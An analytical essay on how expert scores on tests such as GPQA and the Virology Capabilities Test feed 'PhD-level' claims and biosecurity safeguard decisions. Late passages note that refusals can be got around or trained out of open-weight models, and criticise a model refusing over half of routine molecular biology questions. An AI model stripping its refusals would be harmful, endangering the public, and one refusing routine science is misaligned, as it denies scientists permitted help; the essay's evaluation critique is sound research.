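GPQA scores separate specialists from skilled people in other fields. Specialists scored 65%, while non-experts scored 34% even with web access. After correcting for guessing, that corresponds to knowing 53% and 12% of the answers. The non-experts were also highly trained, so the gap mostly reflects knowledge of the particular field rather than general ability or patience with a search engine. Filtering the questions didn't create the gap, since both scores are for the full pool.

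On the VCT, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with internet access scored 5.1%, compared with 22.2% for experts, even though the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30. The novices' score was about what random guessing would earn on the test's shortest questions.

An expert score of 22% can therefore be quite informative. If each question contains six independent statements, as assumed earlier, novices would be right on about 61% of statements and experts on 78%. After correcting for guessing, novices would know 22% of the statements and experts 56%. That gap is about as wide as the one on GPQA, although GPQA's experts scored three times as high.

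Part of the VCT gap exists because SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching. Most of the novices had also studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, so they differed from the virologists in much more than their knowledge of virology. Biochemists or plant scientists would be a tougher comparison group and a closer match to GPQA's non-experts. If such scientists scored 18%, the VCT would mostly be measuring general laboratory experience.

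All of this evidence concerns people. A driving theory test separates drivers from non-drivers quite well because most people study for it while learning to drive, so a high score predicts skills the test never examines, such as steering. Similarly, someone who does well on the VCT has probably spent years in a laboratory, and can probably also keep cells alive and notice when a flask looks wrong.

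A model can learn the answers from text without acquiring any of the other skills. Kearns warns against assuming that a model's behaviour will match our intuitions about human behaviour, and cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. The expert–novice gap is good evidence that the tests can rank people, but using the scores to predict what a model can do, or what someone can do with its help, requires separate evidence.

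### Novices with a model reach the expert score

Zhang and colleagues measured how much access to models improved novices' scores. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, worked through the written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer coding tasks, typically one each, either with models or without. The time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task.

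The participants with models could use several of them, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | below 25.3% | 25.3% | 32.5% |

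Across all the tests, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which somewhat overstates the change in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high.

The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, but these wins are less certain than the improvement from using models. The novices answered 60 VCT questions, with two people assigned to each question. If one person in each pair had a model, the 27.7% score comes from about 60 answers and has a standard error of about 6 points. The novices led the experts by 5.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. On the other two tests in the table, the standard errors would be 7 or 8 points, and the differences from the experts are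 10.3 and 7.2 points.

The models' benefit on the VCT, by contrast, is 22.6 points, about three and a half times its standard error. The true uncertainty is larger in every case, because the same ten people supplied all the answers. The safest conclusion is that models raised novices from near chance to about the experts' level, and it is unclear which group was ahead. The novices had at least three times as long per question, and the experts weren't allowed to use models.

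When a novice with a model scores 27.7%, the score measures the person and the model together, so it doesn't show that the person has the expertise. Most of the score seems to come from the model. About 80% of participants with models asked them for direct answers to key questions, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On the routine molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice what the novices scored with models, so the novices' involvement lowered the score.

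Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the back-and-forth between person and model. But there were only 18 questions, so 27.8% equals five correct answers. A few participants had also found questions from this test posted in full online, so the result is weak evidence that the novices contributed much.

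An expert can also judge when to doubt an answer. Novices who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without them. Virologists may be overconfident too, but they can compare a suggestion with results from their own experiments. A novice who accepts a wrong suggestion may discover the mistake only after weeks of failed work.

In one of the longer tasks, everyone received the main published paper on the method, and participants with models no longer did better, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2% for those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper turned a search for information into reading comprehension. If they are right, much of the help novices got from models was the right information when they needed it. However, the participants' instructions also omitted a required part of the task, which makes the result harder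 to interpret.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on five tasks in a laboratory, attending up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Both groups received no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using models.

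The main measure was whether a participant completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With so few completions, the result is weak evidence about whether models help. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Reliably detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would have required about 250 people in each group.

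Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed at a task with only the internet, about 14 would succeed with models, with an interval of 7 to 26. The estimated probability that models help at all is about 86%. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

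Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Counting only finished sequences misses that progress, much as exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

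Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models partly for their VCT scores, and included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists. In this case, a model's lead over experts on the written test didn't translate into a large, visible gain for novices in the laboratory. The trial had no experts, so we can't tell from it how a model compares with a virologist at the bench. It measured what novices accomplished with a model's help, and someone with more training might have got much more out of the same advice.

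*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, compares this trial with Zhang and colleagues' study and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is the natural reading, and both studies used models from the same period, but their participants were quite different. Half of those in the laboratory trial came from biological sciences, and some tasks left little room for large improvement. Because 55% of people succeeded at cell culture unaided, help could not even double the success rate, while VCT scores starting at 5% can rise fivefold.

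#### Bad hands or bad advice?

The effect may be small because laboratory work depends on manual skill and visual judgment, which text can't supply, but the evidence for this is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is consistent with this explanation. The cell culture results fit it less well. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half the novices managed it without a model.

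Molecular cloning was far harder for them. It involves working out which DNA fragments and reagents to use, a task that looks more like a question on a written test. The models often recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reach a similar conclusion from the participants' conversations with the models. Their reanalysis, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on knowledge wasn't the only barrier. It also found that newer models give more accurate advice than those of mid-2025.

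This makes the VCT look more relevant to practical work. OpenAI's o3 missed 56% of the questions, and a test score averages over questions while an experiment needs every essential step to go right. If each question contained six independent statements, as assumed earlier, o3 judged about 87% of statements correctly. At that accuracy, its advice on a procedure with ten decisions would be entirely right only about a quarter of the time. The participants could make unlimited attempts, but a second attempt helps most when a person can tell which decision was wrong. Virologists can often do this themselves, while a novice may have to ask the model that made the mistake.

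A model with a higher VCT score should help more in the laboratory if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but not much more if the main problem was technique. Repeating the trial with current models would help distinguish these explanations, since GPT-6 Astra scores about 58% on the VCT, compared with 43.8% for o3.

Some newer tests use material closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, in which models interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from the charts and images in published papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that scientists encounter daily. A good score would show that a model can interpret such results, but not that it can run the experiments that produce them.

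### Experts with five hours at a computer

Experts have at most half an hour on the VCT, and both it and GPQA only require choosing among written statements. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared models and experts on three longer tasks that required a working design or program for molecular biology. The experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, plus at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. Together they spent 175 hours on the tasks.

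Even with that much time, the experts' average scores were only 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale that gave partial credit. Nine to 13 people attempted each task. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested outscored the median expert on every task it attempted.

Hardly any of the experts scored close to the average of 0.33. Liu and colleagues also report the share of the 12 experts that each model beat on this task. A model that scored 0.75 beat seven of them, one that scored 0.76 beat 11, and one with a perfect score also beat 11. Together with the average, these figures imply that seven experts scored about zero, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks. The median expert therefore scored roughly zero, and a model could beat that person with almost any partly correct answer. The models that scored 0.9 or more have a much better claim to expert-level performance on the task, because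 they outscored all but one of the experts, including the four who scored about 0.75.

Someone who understands the biology may still score zero on such a task. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as bad indentation before scoring, but still found programming errors in several submissions. They acknowledge that the format may have understated what the experts could do. For two of the tasks, an expert would normally use specialised design software or work by hand instead of writing a program, so a fairer baseline would let people use their usual tools.

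The gap between experts and novices is also less convincing here than on the VCT. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 15 novices who could program attempted the task on which the experts averaged 0.33. Those without models averaged 0.167. With so few people in either group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Experts may well be better at the task, but these scores are poor evidence of it. If success on the task depends mainly on programming skill, a model's high score is stronger evidence that it can program a solution to a biological problem than that it knows more biology than the experts.

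One model did get physical results on one of these tasks, however. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine procedure. A human assistant gave the model photographs of the robot's deck, ran the programs and passed back any error messages. All three experiments worked. The model did better than in the simulated version of the task, probably because it didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulation. So a test score can also understate what a model achieves in practice, at least when a robot does the physical work instead of a novice and someone reports the errors.

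### Twenty attempts at a statistician's job

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the claim that a model performs like an expert with a PhD. It used a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians each wrote a single program to estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets, without seeing the data first. The organisers had generated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects and could measure how far off every estimate was.

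This comparison avoids several problems with the GPQA and VCT baselines. The correct answers don't depend on a few experts' opinions, and the competitors worked in their own speciality, using methods they chose. Their programs were never released publicly, so a model is less likely to have memorised a solution. The competitors had also chosen to enter a contest in their field, which makes them a stronger comparison group than an average sample of people with doctorates.

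Perrett and colleagues gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the competition's instructions 20 times, and ran the program it wrote each time.

| Outcome | Programs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| Ran, but with extreme errors | 5 |
| Ran, but did worse than most of the human entries | 4 |
| Comparable to mid-ranking human entries | 8 |

None of the programs matched the best human entries, even though those entries were ten years old. The two worst programs had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations; for comparison, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is considered large. The eight respectable programs all relied on an existing software package that handles the difficult statistics. When the model tried to write a statistical method from scratch, it often made subtle mistakes that ruined the estimates.

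The design is sound enough to show that this model, given these instructions once, was not a dependable substitute for the statisticians. However, the study tested only one model on one task, and stronger models have come out since. Two of the four authors had co-written the paper on the original competition, but this matters little because the scoring is objective. A more serious limitation is that the human competitors, unlike the model, could test and revise their programs before submitting them. Running one of the worst programs on a small invented dataset would have revealed an error of 100 billion standard deviations.

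A related objection is that better instructions might have improved the results. Perrett and colleagues reply that writing them would take an expert. That is a fair argument about statistical hints, but it is less persuasive about telling the model to run its program and check that the answer is plausible, which requires no expertise.

The experiment also measures how serious a model's errors are. GPQA scores leave this out because the test treats all wrong answers the same, whether they are nearly right or absurd. GPT-5.2, a closely related model, scored 92% on GPQA. On the statistics task, eight of the 20 programs failed to run or produced wildly wrong estimates. With only 20 attempts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Even at the low end, an employer would have to check every program before using it, and might need a statistician to do so.

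## How are these human scores used in "PhD-level" claims and safety decisions?

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it wrote that the model "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. Further down the page, it cautioned that the result didn't make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only "more proficient in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". Eleven months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert in anything. Safety reports also list experts' scores beside those of models that the developer has decided to release.

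### From accuracy on a test to an expert in anything

The o1 claim specifies the test and correctly reports that the model scored higher than the PhDs, though the lead was small enough to be luck. Even the warning is a little generous to the model, because it refers to problems a PhD would be expected to solve, and OpenAI's PhDs missed about 30% of the questions.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), makes claims that differ widely in scope. It reports a GPQA score of 88.4% for GPT‑5 pro, a version that reasons for longer. On an internal benchmark of work from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering, OpenAI found GPT‑5 "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". The post also says that using the model should feel like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". That phrase appears well away from the test results,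 in a passage about making the model flatter users less and use fewer emojis.

Altman went further in person. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reported that at a briefing he likened GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and said that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic". PBS reported that at the livestreamed launch he spoke of "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand". A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his company's chatbot, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything".

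Altman was describing how a conversation feels, so his claim is hard to refute, but that feeling is weak evidence of expertise. People outside a field often can't tell a right answer from a fluent wrong one, so the feeling of talking to an expert is least reliable in fields the user doesn't know, which is where they most need an expert.

No human fits the literal claim of PhD-level expertise "in anything." Skilled people scored 34% on GPQA questions outside their own fields, so a chemist with a doctorate has PhD-level expertise in chemistry but in little else. On OpenAI's own occupational benchmark, the experts did better in about half of the cases, and that result also contradicts the claim. OpenAI states in the launch post that ChatGPT doesn't replace a medical professional.

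In November 2025, Google made a claim between these extremes. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* says the model "demonstrates PhD-level reasoning" and cites scores of 91.9% on GPQA Diamond and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam as evidence. This claim is only about reasoning. The GPQA score is well above that of OpenAI's PhDs. The Humanity's Last Exam score can't support the label by itself, because Google gave no PhD score to compare it with.

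| Date | Who, about which model | Words | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1 | "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" | A score on one test |
| July 2025 | Musk, Grok | "better than PhD level in everything" | A person's whole competence, in every field |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases" | A range of work tasks |
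| August 2025 | Altman, GPT-5 | "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" | A person's whole competence, in every field |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 | "PhD-level reasoning" | One ability, inferred from two test scores |
| April 2026 | SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | "exceeding all expert human scores" | Scores on four knowledge tests |

The last claim is the most recent and one of the narrowest. SecureBio used it in a technical assessment and noted that the experts often answered only a subset of the questions. Executives made the claims about overall competence when speaking to the public.

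### What Hassabis objected to

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in September 2025 that some competitors describe today's systems as "PhD intelligences". "I think that's a nonsense", he said. "They have some capabilities that are PhD level, but they're not in general capable" (The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025).

He argued that a system with general intelligence would perform consistently at PhD level in every area, whereas the chatbots of the time could fail at high school maths or simple counting if someone phrased the question in a certain way. He also thought they couldn't yet come up with a new hypothesis. To test for this ability, he proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1901 and seeing whether it arrives at special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905.

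The relativity test is too hard a standard for "PhD-level" claims, since hardly anyone with a doctorate could pass it, and Hassabis offered it as a test for artificial general intelligence. His point about consistency is a stronger objection. An employer who hires a chemist assumes the chemist can count, because people with the harder skill nearly always have the easier one. A high GPQA score doesn't justify the same assumption about a model. Models have improved since the 2025 mistakes he cited, but the objection still applies unless someone has checked the easier skills separately.

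Hassabis was talking about rivals, so he had an interest in the matter. Two months later, his own company used similar language in its Gemini 3 post, which refers to "PhD-level reasoning" and which SiliconANGLE (2025) attributes to Hassabis himself. The two statements are compatible, since he had allowed that some capabilities are at PhD level, but someone who read only the post would be unlikely to guess that he rejects the general claim.

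Press reports intensified the dispute. Tangermann, in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, covered the remark under a headline accusing OpenAI of lying, although Hassabis had not named a company or accused anyone of dishonesty.

Carissa Véliz, of the Institute for Ethics in AI, told the BBC that the excitement around GPT-5 might be "mostly marketing", and that such systems mimic human reasoning without truly emulating it. Her second point matters for predicting how they will do on untested work, where an imitation may fail in places that real understanding would not. It doesn't cast doubt on the test scores, because a good enough imitation of reasoning earns the same marks.

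### The virology result on its way to Congress

SecureBio also began with a narrow claim, that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott brought it to a wider audience the same week in AI Frontiers. They kept the percentiles and mentioned that the questions matched each expert's sub-field, but left out the experts' average score of 22.1%. A reader could easily assume that virologists got most of the questions right and the models got nearly all of them right.

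Hendrycks and Hiscott also consider the test a "reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability" and argue that public access to such models raises biological risk by orders of magnitude. They reason that only a few hundred people come from the top virology programmes, and those people have shown no wish to start a pandemic, but if hundreds of millions of people can get the same skills from a chatbot, some of them may want to.

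The argument can hold even if a model gives very few users a virologist's practical skill. If the share were, hypothetically, one in a thousand, that would be 300,000 people among 300 million users. But if it were one in a hundred million, that would be three people, and the conclusion would fail. A written test can't distinguish between these cases, and the laboratory trial of novices found no large benefit from models of that period. So Hendrycks and Hiscott claim more than the VCT can show when they write that the amplified risk has now been "demonstrated".

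In December 2025, Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a US House subcommittee that "some LLMs now outperform expert virologists" on a benchmark of virology knowledge (Pannu, 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). She also cited GPQA as evidence that the latest models "exceed human expert performance in academic subjects including biology".

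Pannu kept several qualifications. She wrote "some" models, named the test, and said that it assesses knowledge. She also listed tests on which models did worse, including one where they were still far from working as independent bioinformaticians. Her two sentences on GPQA and the VCT don't mention how low the virologists scored, that each of them answered a tailored subset, or that there were probably few of them. A member of Congress would most need to know how low the scores were, because "outperform expert virologists" sounds like mastery, but the model it describes may get half of the questions wrong.

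A similar gap affects her statement that models outperformed most experts on ABC-Bench, the set of longer molecular biology tasks. The median expert scored roughly zero on one of those tasks, so a model could outperform most experts on it with a very low score.

Pannu was more careful than AI Frontiers about the risk itself. She said that accurate biological information "could potentially" help someone plan an attack, but noted that bioweapons knowledge is only a part of biology and that the latest models refuse many questions about it. She used the expert comparison as background, and most of her recommendations don't depend on it. She asked Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to keep tracking language models with benchmarks and evaluations. Her other four requests concerned specialised biological AI models, biological data, biosafety rules for AI-designed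 organisms, and gene synthesis.

### What the scores do in developers' reports

In the reports below, the virologists' score has a weaker role than it would if developers turned on safeguards whenever a model beat it.

In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used the VCT alongside other tests. For example, OpenAI had o3 answer long-form questions about biological risk, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues searched the three developers' reports for any result that the developer said would have overturned its conclusion about the model, but none of the reports specified one concretely.

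OpenAI used a different standard in its decision on GPT-5 that August. Under its safety policy, a model has "High" biological capability if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Beating virologists on a written test doesn't show how much a model could help a novice do this. OpenAI stated that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the definition. It treated the model as High anyway, as "a precautionary approach", and applied the safeguards for that level: training the model to avoid harmful answers, monitoring conversations with automatic classifiers, and enforcing its rules against users who break them.

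Meta's Code World Model is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Meta's report on the model compares its scores with those of human experts and three other open models.

| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | Lowest of the other three | Highest of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 22.0% | 23.8% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 31.2% | 33.2% | 48.1% |
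| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 47.4% |

If beating the experts had been the trigger, fractions of a point would have decided two of the three tests. Code World Model beat the experts by 0.2 points on human pathogens and fell short by 0.3 on molecular biology, but its scores are uncertain by six to eight points. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists the human scores with an error of ±0.0, which would mean that another panel of virologists would have scored exactly the same. A rough estimate of the error for the original panel is closer to ±5 points.

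Meta released Code World Model because it scored no higher than similar open models, so Meta reasoned that the release would add little to the existing risk, which it rated "moderate". The experts' scores only gave context for the decision. The human baseline is low enough that a fairly small model built for programming does about as well as the virologists.

Reflection AI followed the same reasoning with its open-weight model Beam. On the text-only questions of the VCT's second edition, Beam scored 52% against the experts' 21.1%. Reflection AI still rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", the label for a model that makes no material difference compared with open models already available. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Beam ranked first of 13 models with 61%, but it led the second-place model by only 0.3 points.

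| Model and date | Experts' score printed beside the VCT result | What the decision rested on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | Yes | Several tests together |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Several tests together |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | No | Several tests together |
| Meta's Code World Model, May 2026 | 22.0% | Comparison with three open models |
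| Reflection AI's Beam, 2026 | 21.1% | Comparison with 12 open models, tests of refusals and a small trial |

Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already free to download. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can be only slightly better than the last, and so "immaterial", while the whole field improves a lot. The strongest open model in Meta's comparison scored 40.7% on the VCT's text questions, and the strongest in Reflection AI's scored 56.4%, though the second figure is for a newer edition of the test, so the comparison is rough. The human score is a good one to keep reporting because it doesn't change with each release.

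Reflection AI's small trial shows how hard it is to replace the written tests with something better. Twenty people without scientific training spent five hours planning a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, on paper only. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, even though Beam had more than doubled the experts' score on the VCT.

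However, one person using Kimi K3 scored 56. Reflection AI treats this as an outlier and concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but that conclusion is too strong. An attack needs only one capable person, so this score matters more than the median. One success in ten is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Without a comparison group that used no model, it is impossible to tell whether that person needed the model's help.

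### Why set the line low?

Reed and colleagues describe performance below expert level as a natural threshold for "ruling out" risk. The idea is that a model that can't match a virologist at written troubleshooting probably can't replace one as an adviser. If nearly every dangerous model would score above the threshold, a score above it is an early warning and a score below it is some reassurance. Doctors use screening tests the same way. A good one misses few cases, and patients who test positive get a more specific test.

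Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue against raising the threshold for concern. Virologists have enough skill to cause serious harm, yet they score below the leading models. If a developer worries only about models that score even higher, its test would classify a real virologist as "not concerning enough", which is absurd.

The argument rebuts the claim that a score of 22% is too low to matter, but it doesn't show that a model with that score is as dangerous as a virologist, who also has years of laboratory practice.

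A low score is reassuring only if the model attempted the questions. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test when SecureBio tested it. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score can't exceed 10%, far below the experts' 31%. But on the questions it did answer, it did better than GPT-5.5. The model had the knowledge, and a user who got around the refusals could have obtained it. With an open-weight model, a user can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Meta's tests didn't cover this, because the company assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in language models.

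#### When nearly every model passes

Beating the experts' score is weaker evidence that a model could give dangerous help when more harmless models also beat it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models could give dangerous help, and 95% of those beat the experts' score. Only 10% of the harmless models beat it early on, but 90% do after general progress.

| | Models that pass | Dangerous share of those that pass | Models that fail | Dangerous share of those that fail |
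|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 10% of harmless models pass | 95 dangerous, 90 harmless | 51% | 5 dangerous, 810 harmless | 0.6% |
| Later: 90% of harmless models pass | 95 dangerous, 810 harmless | 10.5% | 5 dangerous, 90 harmless | 5.3% |

Before the test, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Passing the test raises that chance to 51% early on, but only to 10.5% later.

In general, after a model passes, the odds that it is dangerous equal the odds before the test multiplied by the share of dangerous models that pass and divided by the share of harmless models that pass. The multiplier is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 early on and 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 later. A fail divides the odds by 18 early on (0.90 / 0.05). Later it is still somewhat informative, since it halves the odds (0.10 / 0.05), but few models fail by then.

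Real models seem to have reached the later stage. All 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the experts' reference scores on human pathogens and molecular biology. The weakest model on human pathogens scored 48.3%, against 31% for the experts. When every model passes, the multiplier is exactly 1. This isn't evidence that the models are harmless, because all 13 would pass whether or not they were dangerous.

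The VCT gave leading developers little early warning, because their models had already passed the expert score when they first saw the test. Low scores could still have reassured people about smaller models, but by 2026 even Code World Model matched the experts.

A developer can still learn something from the size of the score. A model that gets 60% of the VCT right is more likely to give dangerous advice than one that gets 25%, though both pass. But it is hard to decide which higher score should cause concern, because no group of people has scored 60%, so nobody knows what other abilities tend to come with that score.

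### Too early or too late

A developer can mistakenly put safeguards on a model that doesn't need them or leave a dangerous model without them. How often it should risk the first mistake to avoid the second depends on how bad each would be.

In the invented example, if safeguards carry a loss of 1 unit and leaving a dangerous model unprotected carries a loss of 100, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that a model is dangerous is above 1%. In the early stage, the test result determines whether a model should have them, because the chance is 51% for a model that passes and 0.6% for one that fails. In the later stage, the chance is above 1% whether a model passes or fails, so every model should have safeguards. If the loss from an unprotected dangerous model is only 5 units, the threshold rises to 20%, and no model in the later stage needs safeguards, whatever its score. Another VCT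 score won't resolve a disagreement about safeguards at that stage, because the disagreement is about the losses or about how common dangerous models are.

Unnecessary safeguards mostly burden legitimate scientists. Opus 4 refused to answer more than half of the questions in the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, although the test covers routine methods. Refusing to help a biologist with a failed western blot does not make the public safer.

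Extra caution needn't interfere that much with ordinary use. SecureBio also has a refusal test, with 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Despite its extra caution, Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless requests, while the 12 other models answered between 97.7% and 100%. But Beam failed to refuse more than a third of the high-risk requests.

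Acting late is risky partly because safeguards take time to build. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, a developer has to define which questions a model should refuse, collect examples, train filters with experts' help, test them and then install them in every product. They estimate that this can take months, and in the meantime anyone can use the unprotected model. If the model's weights are open, unprotected copies stay in circulation permanently, because the developer can't recall what people have already downloaded.

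OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-5 answers critics who say that a pass proves nothing, because a large enough chance of serious harm justifies a precaution even without proof. OpenAI also said that turning the safeguards on early would "increase readiness" for models that clearly need them. This is sensible, because filters that have been in public use for a year will probably work better than unused ones.

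The reply fits poorly with how OpenAI sold the model. Altman described GPT-5 to the public as a legitimate PhD-level expert in any area on the same day that the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice do biological harm. If Altman's description were literally true, GPT-5 could advise a beginner as a virologist would, and that would seem to be meaningful help. Safeguards can't explain the discrepancy, because the definition of High concerns what the model is capable of. More likely, the safety statement was more careful than Altman's description.

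Developers can also make early precautions less disruptive by applying them selectively. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer sensitive questions partially or in general terms, where earlier models had refused. Hendrycks and Hiscott propose filtering new users' questions about dangerous pathogens by default and lifting the filter for researchers who prove their work is legitimate. With measures like these, if a precaution proves unnecessary, a virologist will have had to do some paperwork but will still have been able to use the model.

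A high score can also prompt a closer look. As well as testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio had three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spend about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. They found that it usually gave general ideas and withheld practical detail. They judged that this probably limits how much the model helps novices, but that it may still help experienced people plan research. The VCT could not have shown this difference because it tests only whether the model answers questions correctly.

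Even with these measures, if a developer imposes safeguards without proof of danger, it is unclear what evidence would justify lifting or tightening them. Under the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied, developers should state in advance what would prove their conclusion wrong. For GPT-5, OpenAI could have specified the size of a trial and how much better novices with the model would have to do than novices without it before the company called the danger real.
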